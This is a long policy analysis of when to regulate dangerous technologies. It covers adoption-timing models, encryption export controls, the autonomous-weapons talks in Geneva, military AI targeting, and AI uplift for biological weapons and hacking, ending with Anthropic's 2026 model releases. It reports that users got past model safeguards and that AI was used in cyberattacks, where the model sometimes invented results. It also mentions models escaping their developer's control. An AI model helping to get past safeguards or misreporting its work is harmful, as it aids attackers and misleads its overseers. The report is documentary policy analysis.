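The example leaves out at least two things that could matter. It counts the damage as a loss that a society can absorb, which would be wrong for a catastrophe that ended the society. It also assumes that the truth emerges after three years whatever the government does. If an early control slowed research and delayed the answer until year six, waiting would be better by 16.5 instead of 3 in the first case, and acting now would still be better in the second, but by 18.5 instead of 32.

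### How economists think society learns

Economic models of new technologies disagree about timing mainly because they make different assumptions about learning. In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, learning takes only time. An economy can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some of the sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If μ is the probability that the danger is real and λ is the yearly rate at which a real danger would reveal itself, then

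dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent probability (μ) that the new technology can cause a disaster, and assume a 5 percent yearly rate of disaster (λ) if it can. By this formula, 20 years without a disaster would lower μ to about 8 percent, and 40 would lower it to about 3 percent. A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back if a disaster happens. In their example, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

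A better technology should spread more slowly, because the damage it could do grows along with its abilities, while a short delay matters little to a society that expects enormous gains later. This result holds only when the potential damage is large compared with what the technology produces. Private companies would adopt the technology too early in any case, because they bear only part of the damage.

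The model's weak point is its assumption that people learn about a technology's dangers just as fast when hardly anyone uses it as when it is used everywhere. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms are discovered only through real use, and often reaches the opposite conclusion.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage of 3 in each. Without any learning, a regulator should allow it only if the probability of harm is below one third. Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals the truth and that the regulator can withdraw a harmful technology. The expected value, ignoring discounting, is

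(1 − 3μ) + (1 − μ)

The first part is the result of the trial period, and the second is the benefit of continuing if the technology proves safe. The sum is positive whenever μ is below one half, so a regulator should sometimes allow a technology that it expects to do more harm than good at first, to find out whether it is safe. Gans compares four situations. In the table, an optimist is a regulator who, before learning anything, expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

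| How regulators learn | If they can withdraw the technology | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Learning favours faster adoption | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| From laboratory tests or time | Learning makes no difference | Optimists should slow down; pessimists should not change |

Gans mostly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker computer security, which a government can observe and try to repair. His argument for speed is much weaker for weapons, because learning from real use could mean learning from a mass-casualty event, and a government often can't withdraw a weapon or a dangerous method once other people have it.

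Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, look for a policy between acting early and waiting. They assume that a trial with a limited number of users can reveal the risk, that regulators can still stop a wider release, and that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. In their model, a test with a fraction f of the users needed for certainty gives an answer with probability f^α, where α is less than 1. If α is 0.5, a quarter of those users gives a 50 percent chance of an answer, so small tests give a higher chance of an answer per user than large ones.

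A tax on expected harm does not solve the problem in this model, because the regulator does not know how optimistic each developer is and so can't predict how the developer will respond. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator does best by first deciding whether a product needs a trial, then using the results to decide whether to allow its release. The American guidelines on gene splicing, which officials loosened when the feared outbreaks did not happen, worked roughly this way. A small trial is less informative about deliberate misuse, because a few approved users are unlikely to include a terrorist.

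In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They assume that nobody can scale a technology back once it has grown, that the company developing it is more willing to take risks than society is, and that the regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants. They prove that the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may have grown by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Of the rules that protect equally well against the worst case, it is the only one that a regulator would always have reason to keep following. The proof does not determine how high the cap should be, and it depends on the regulator being able to enforce it.

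In all these models, delay helps by providing information. It can also provide time to build defences. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its AI and safety research. In this model, slower progress alone makes matters worse, because existing systems remain dangerous for longer and each new advance is as risky as before. Delay helps only if the company uses the extra time for effective safety research.

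Gan's main scenario has a limit on monthly risk and a deadline of 30 months. Its numbers come from forecasters' judgements, not measurements. Without protection, the most advanced system would carry about 57 times the permitted risk. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, it could halve the risk roughly every three months and would meet the limit in about 17 months. If the research were only half as productive as assumed, the company would need about 34 months, and no rule could meet both the limit and the deadline. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a government could not know whether it could keep a promise to meet both.

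### American encryption exports

For decades the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials feared that foreign governments, criminals and terrorists would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence agencies. The government restricted exports of ordinary software containing strong encryption before such products were in wide use abroad, and without waiting for an attack. In that sense the control was early, although armies had used ciphers for centuries.

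US export controls on encryption did little harm while few people outside governments and banks wanted it. They did more harm in the 1990s, when companies began selling software and taking payments over the internet. From 1992 the government quickly approved some mass-market products for export if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to guess as a 40-bit one. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to most foreigners. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message protected by the 40-bit version in eight days, using computers at his workplace and two universities.

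Meanwhile the control was becoming less effective. An American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had broken the export rules, then dropped the case in January 1996. Foreign companies could also write their own software, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that they were losing customers to these competitors because of the rules.

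The government loosened its export controls on encryption in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the ordinary dual-use list. It also let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The following year a federal appeals court ruled that the limits on publishing encryption code violated free speech, although it later agreed to rehear the case. New rules in January 2000 let companies export most retail encryption products, with keys of any length, after a single government review.

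Officials relaxed the encryption rules because they had come to cost more and achieve less. Criminals and terrorists still used encryption, and American intelligence agencies still worried about it. In the worked example, a control that prevents only a tenth of the damage is not worth its cost even when the danger is certain, and by 2000 many people thought the encryption rules had reached that point. The rules may still have been worthwhile in earlier years, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can tell, because the messages the rules enabled those agencies to read are secret.

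The control was also easier to repeal than many others would be. Large software companies were losing sales and could lobby against it, and civil liberties groups could challenge it in court. A rule that burdens a few scientists, or holds back products that nobody has invented yet, has no such opponents and could last much longer.

Some of the damage outlasted the repeal. Programmers had built the weak export ciphers into web software so that American and foreign computers could communicate, and many never removed them. In 2015, 15 years after the government stopped requiring export-grade keys, researchers discovered an attack called FREAK that could trick modern browsers and websites into using them.

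## Autonomous weapons and AI targeting

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, and both problems in Collingridge's dilemma have hindered the talks. At first, nobody knew how such weapons would behave in battle. By 2026, several of the strongest military powers had invested heavily in them and did not want binding limits.

### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

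An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks a target without further action by a human operator. The *Rolling text* (2025) uses a similar definition. It comes from the GGE on LAWS, the group of government experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A person still launches the weapon and may limit where and for how long it searches, but does not choose the particular vehicle or soldier it hits.

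Targeting software sorts through drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and other data to recommend targets, and a person then decides whether to attack. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, many participants at talks in Geneva worried that military AI speeds up combat decisions, leaving less time for human judgement and making mistakes more likely to kill civilians.

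The difference between autonomous weapons and AI targeting shrinks when people have little time to check a recommendation. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, mentions a reported American aim of making 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer checking them all would have 3.6 seconds for each, while a hundred officers sharing the work would have six minutes for each. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told *+972 Magazine* that he had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine every target independently.

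A ban on autonomous weapons would not necessarily cover such software, because a human gives the order to attack.

### From an early ban to rules for weapons in use

In April 2013 a coalition that included Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted an early ban. In a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist yet" and were years, not decades, away. Human Rights Watch asked governments to agree in December 2016 to negotiate a ban and to finish negotiations within one or two years.

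Governments moved much more slowly. They held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, then formalized the expert group so it could meet every year, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the next review conference, in December 2021, Russia and the United States opposed a treaty and the members failed to agree on one, Amnesty International UK reported at the time.

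Campaigners meanwhile changed their demands. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or have effects nobody can adequately predict, and restricting the rest. By November 2026 Brazil's delegate was telling the CCW that the weapons were already in use and warning, "We are late in developing these norms."

Whether Brazil is right depends on reports that are hard to verify. A UN panel's March 2021 report on the war in Libya gave the talks new urgency, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Fortune (2021) noted reports of similar weapons in two other conflicts, and journalists have since described cases in Ukraine.

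| Conflict | Reported use | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, programmed to attack without a link to an operator, pursued retreating troops | The UN panel did not establish that a drone had chosen its own target or killed anyone that way |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Azerbaijan used autonomous munitions against Armenian forces | Operators can also direct some munitions of this type |
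| Gaza, 2021 | Israel deployed autonomous guns | Deployment does not show that the guns fired without human approval |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Troops made early use of fully autonomous drones | The reports do not rule out human control |

A few months before the 2026 conference, the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that anyone had ever used such a weapon, according to Swissinfo. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that humans remain in control for now, though sometimes very remotely. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists told the Associated Press that armies had used drones able to strike independently, but only a few times. An investigator would usually need the drone's software or records to tell whether a person chose the target, because the wreckage looks the same either way.

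The dating also depends on whether older weapons count as autonomous. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without a human decision. If such weapons count, any treaty signed now would be late under both coding rules used here, because many navies rely on them. A treaty limited to weapons that select people as targets would be late under the any-use rule if any of the disputed reports is true, but it could still be early under the widespread-use rule.

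### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Most wanted to, but the counts of supporters measure different things.

| States | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 7 | Negotiating a protocol within one year, in 2027 |
| 50 | A strict negotiating mandate, in a joint call on 22 October |
| More than 70 | Starting negotiations on a legal instrument, by the ICRC's count |
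| 98 | A binding instrument, or at least openness to negotiating one |
| 163 | A UN resolution on the subject, in a vote on 29 October |

The figure of 98 comes from the campaign's own monitoring during the conference. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* describes them all as supporters, while the legal news site Jurist describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiations. The difference matters because some of the support was tentative. France and Germany joined the call of 22 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), but by the opening day they and Britain were proposing an instrument that might not be binding, according to a campaigner quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

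The main proposal came from Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee. He called for 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). But the CCW decides by consensus, so any member could block the proposal. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept observers, including the European Union, out of the formal sessions. The others continued informally to get around Russia's veto (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

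The most detailed account of the drafting is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. His publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but he reports the successive wordings closely enough to show what each concession gave away:

- **Thursday evening.** The draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
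- **Friday afternoon.** A new version proposed negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what that meant.
- **Friday night.** The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- **About 2:00 on Saturday.** The text still said "negotiate" and still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", but it no longer required anything binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
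- **By 3:30.** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

An hour later the delegates announced that they would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group's 2021 mandate had been to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). In 2023 members asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025), and it agreed on those elements in September 2026. Over five years the members had moved from elaborating possible measures to elaborating an instrument, but they still had not promised to make it legally binding.

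Russia and the United States argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States proposed five more years of talks, aimed at voluntary guidelines. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, it had promised American dominance in autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

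Observers disagree about how to divide the blame. Løvold holds both Russia and the United States responsible. Diplomats who spoke to *The Guardian* accused Russia of filibustering in bad faith but said the American delegates had sought a text everyone could accept. Other governments may have been content to let Russia take the criticism. Two EU diplomats told *Politico* that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

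The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The members will then have to agree by consensus, so Russia and the United States will keep their vetoes. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a binding treaty. The CCW's history gives reason for pessimism. Its members last placed new limits on a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines, and the protocol they added in 2003 deals only with clearing explosives after a war.

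### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in the town of Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The school strike is the deadliest known event that people have linked to military AI through a specific error, but how much AI contributed is disputed.

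Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

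Palantir's claim that its program did not malfunction is compatible with the officials' claim that people trusted it too much. If a database still listed the building as a military site, the software could have passed on the error while working as intended, and a hurried officer could have approved the strike because the recommendation looked sound. The school may also have been on a target list before any AI was involved. Outsiders cannot tell what happened without the Pentagon's findings.

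Each explanation also calls for a different control. Old intelligence calls for a duty to recheck targets, and ignored warnings call for a way to stop a strike when someone raises a doubt. Overreliance on AI might call for a limit on how many recommendations one person may approve in an hour. None of these controls is a rule about autonomous weapons as the CCW's experts define them, because in every public account a human makes the final decision.

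The strike has not been a triggering event so far. No government has adopted a control and cited Minab as the reason. Support at the UN has not surged either. The October 2026 resolution won the backing of 163 states, about as many as the 166 that backed a similar one in December 2024, more than a year before the strike. NPR's report on the Geneva talks traced the demand for rules to drone attacks in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza and did not mention the school. In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which suggests that the strike did not reduce American interest in the technology.

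Minab lacked two things that helped other disasters lead to rules: a publicly established cause and an agreed proposal ready for governments to adopt. The most developed proposal in Geneva concerned a technology other than targeting software. The Pentagon's findings could establish the cause, but attention may have moved on by the time they appear.

### Whether the laser ban is a good precedent

In 2015, Human Rights Watch used the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers as the precedent for an early ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that both weapons threatened civilians, could spread to repressive governments and armed groups, and offended the public conscience, which international law recognises as a standard where no specific treaty applies. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers had warned that year that autonomous weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they would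 be cheap and need no rare materials.

The memorandum also argues that a ban on fully autonomous weapons need not hold back useful technology. The ban could exempt self-driving cars and remotely piloted drones, as the laser protocol exempted range-finders, and would restrict research only if its results could serve no other purpose or its sponsors explicitly intended them for such weapons. Human Rights Watch accepted that autonomous weapons differ from blinding lasers, but argued that they were more dangerous to civilians and therefore needed a ban more.

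Crootof replied in 2015 that the laser ban was a poor precedent because blinding lasers fit her list of traits that help a ban succeed much better than autonomous weapons do. Blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapon with little military value, and armies had other ways to do the same job. Autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to aircraft, ships, missiles and guns. It also lets a weapon react faster than a person and keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, and armies have few other ways to get these advantages.

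*Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an essay on the ICRC's law and policy blog, describes another difference. The prospect of permanent blindness from lasers horrified people, whereas a drone that chooses its own target causes the same wounds as a piloted one. The essay still uses the laser case as a guide to timing, arguing that governments are most likely to accept a ban during a short "viability window", when a weapon is almost ready for battle but no army has used it.

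Eleven years of talks without a treaty fit Crootof's argument better than Human Rights Watch's, but they do not prove it. Under consensus rules, one or two determined opponents could block even a ban that most armies could accept, as the only government opposed to a laser protocol could have done in 1995 had it not changed its mind. Supporters can also meet part of her objection by seeking a ban only on weapons that target people, which would be much narrower than a ban on autonomy and would spare the guns that protect ships from missiles. This narrower ban would not answer her point about military value, since attacking soldiers is one of the things armies most want the drones to do. And if the reports from Ukraine are accurate, the viability window for small drones has already closed.

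### Existing law or a treaty outside the CCW

The laws of war already require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Most states have also promised in a 1977 treaty to review whether each new weapon can comply. Supporters of relying on existing law argue that these duties apply however a weapon selects its target, and will still apply as the technology changes in ways that treaty drafters can't foresee today. Some add that autonomous weapons may be more precise than soldiers, who can act out of revenge or panic, and that if so, banning the weapons too early would lead to more civilian deaths.

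Governments also fear that restraint would help a less scrupulous enemy. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Each country might be safer if all accepted limits, but a country that accepts them alone is worse off.

The ICRC answers that existing law does not sufficiently address the particular risks of these weapons. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that a commander remains accountable for an attack because nobody can hold a machine accountable. Both sides accept that principle but disagree about whether it can work when a commander could not have predicted what the weapon would attack. Hinds also objects to letting an algorithm decide who dies, however accurate it is.

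The laser talks are a useful test of the claim that existing law makes a treaty unnecessary. India supported the protocol because it believed that deliberate blinding was already illegal. Sweden agreed about the law but wrote in 1994 that a general principle usually needs specific rules before anyone can say whether a particular weapon is illegal. A treaty can therefore be useful even when existing law already applies to a weapon. The argument about unpredictable technology is harder to answer, though negotiators can reduce the problem by writing rules about human control rather than particular machines.

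Those who want a treaty soon increasingly look beyond the CCW. After the failure of 2021, campaigners proposed a separate process like those that produced the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, and Løvold drew the same conclusion in 2026. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told *The Guardian* that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, about as long as the Oslo Process took. In a process that allows voting, the roughly 98 states open to binding rules could agree without Russia or the United States. According to the ICRC blog's essay, even a ban that both countries rejected would do much to stigmatise the weapons.

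But stigma may be harder to create than it was for mines, whose victims were easy to identify. If investigators cannot tell whether a person or a program chose a target, a government can deny having broken the norm. Verification would also be difficult, because a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. Vaynman and Volpe place drones in their "dead zone" for arms control. The five countries that left the mine treaty out of fear of Russia would have the same reason to avoid a treaty on autonomous weapons.

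A treaty among states would also do little about non-state users. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules, told NPR that criminal groups and individuals can already buy or build autonomous weapons. Limiting their access would require controls on parts, software and sales, which neither the CCW's draft elements nor a humanitarian ban would necessarily include.

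## AI that could help build weapons or attack computer systems

A person who wants to make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers might get help from the same AI models that students use for homework. Researchers call the resulting increase in a person's ability to cause harm "uplift", and usually measure it by comparing people who have an AI model with similar people who have only the internet. In biology, the two largest recent studies, one of work on a computer and the other of work in a laboratory, got very different results.

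### Biology on a screen and at the bench

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on hard biology problems as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one longer task, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

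Experts had also taken four of the eight tests without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that most users were not using them as effectively as they could. About 90 percent of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

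Making a virus is much harder than answering questions about one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the practical skills of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

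Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it. Even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a huge effect, but AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or doubled it. AI users also got further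 through the procedures, even when they did not finish them.

The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Laboratory work depends partly on manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. But both studies used models from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so neither study can show how much uplift the models of late 2026 provide.

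### Anthropic's tests of newer models

Developers test their own models before releasing them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 assessed the model against two capability thresholds, measured levels of ability at which stated restrictions take effect. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

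Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the first threshold, though it concedes that it is hard to be sure. It concluded that the model had not crossed the second. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with the model rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Their median score was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. These ratings are weak evidence about chemical weapons because they are few and contradictory.

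The testers also found large errors in the model's answers, as well as assurances that practical obstacles would not matter. Users who knew enough to challenge the answers caught more of these mistakes. A novice might therefore get less reliable help than an expert from the same model, although the first threshold is mainly about novices.

In one exercise, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in using AI and asked them to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from those of the general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model. But every team used the model, so the exercise did not directly measure how much it helped.

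The results for the next version, Mythos 5.2, were slightly better. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, quotes Anthropic's report that reproducing the teams' work without AI would have taken an estimated 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross the second threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not clearly said what result would have changed its mind.

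### Computer attacks and the first casualties

Hacking requires no laboratory work, so a model that can do the computer work can carry out most of an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5, released in June, can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

Criminals and spies have already used AI models to support cyberattacks. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were using language models for tasks such as research and writing code. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Three months later it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated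 that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in that campaign, though it sometimes invented results. These cases involved stolen data rather than deaths or injuries.

On 1 January 2025 an American soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT about explosives. He killed himself, and seven people had minor injuries. That May a man died while bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and injured four others. Prosecutors said he had used an AI chat program in his research. Neither bombing was a mass-casualty event, and consulting an AI model doesn't prove that an attacker needed it. The strike on a school in Minab was a mass-casualty event, but AI's role in it is disputed.

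### Company thresholds from May 2025

Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons, though its tests had not established that it had. Zhang and colleagues note that the decision was based partly on trials in which novices used the model to plan how to acquire biological weapons. The safeguards included filters on weapons-related requests and tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

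OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it began treating its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. The following month, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level for providing weapons-related help. At all three companies, test results prompted the restrictions.

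By late 2026 Anthropic was selling two versions of the same underlying model. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters on biology and hacking. Mythos has fewer filters, and organisations must apply for access and show that they have a beneficial use for it. This resembles the American rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens.

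A company that sells an AI model also decides which results count as dangerous, and it can loosen its own rules as easily as it can tighten them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85 percent in August because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. It continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In the same month, Anthropic announced a revised threshold for new types of biological and chemical weapons in its *Risk Report* (2026). Neither change shows bad faith, and American officials relaxed the 1976 gene-splicing guidelines in much the same way.

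### California, New York and the European Union

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have imposed stricter safety duties on AI developers. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. On 29 September 2025 he signed Senate Bill 53, which applies to the developers of the most powerful models.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack in which a hacker closely supervises the model seems to fall outside this definition.

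California's law applies even if nobody has died. Its casualty figure determines which dangers a developer must plan for. Large developers must publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, or pay penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They may change the plan if they publish the new version with their reasons. California has therefore made parts of the companies' voluntary policies legally binding, but it lets the companies decide what those policies contain. The law does not let officials stop a release.

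New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a higher casualty threshold than California's law. The bill defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, and forbade developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which does not ban such releases. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

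The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signatories agree to assess and reduce several severe risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction and with cyberattacks. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the code explains how to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on every provider of such models. The act defines a serious incident much more broadly than the American laws define catastrophe, because a single death is enough. From August 2026, the act also lets the European Commission impose fines and, if necessary, order a company to withdraw a model.

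The EU had proposed the AI Act in 2021 and added most of its rules on general-purpose models after the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Legislators in all three places were responding to the technology's spread and to experts' predictions about it.

The American state laws may not last. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order to discourage state rules that conflicted with his administration's lighter approach, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). In it, he told officials to work with Congress on a single federal law that would override them. Jenner & Block, another law firm, expected California to be a likely target (*Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*).

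### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Within six months the administration was building its own system for examining AI models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its first Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities.

The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it a few hours beforehand. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other technology leaders had objected by telephone. Some opponents feared that the order would slow American companies in their race with China, and others worried that a voluntary review would become a licensing system in practice. An earlier draft had given the government 90 days to review each model.

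The version that Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut this to 30 days. It directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, and may help officials choose those partners. The order does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

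It also states that nothing in its section on these models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped him.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important computer systems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards. When a user asked Fable about certain sensitive topics, a weaker model answered instead.

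Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards, according to Cai and Haslett's Politico report, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026). Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said officials had asked for the company's opinion. Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

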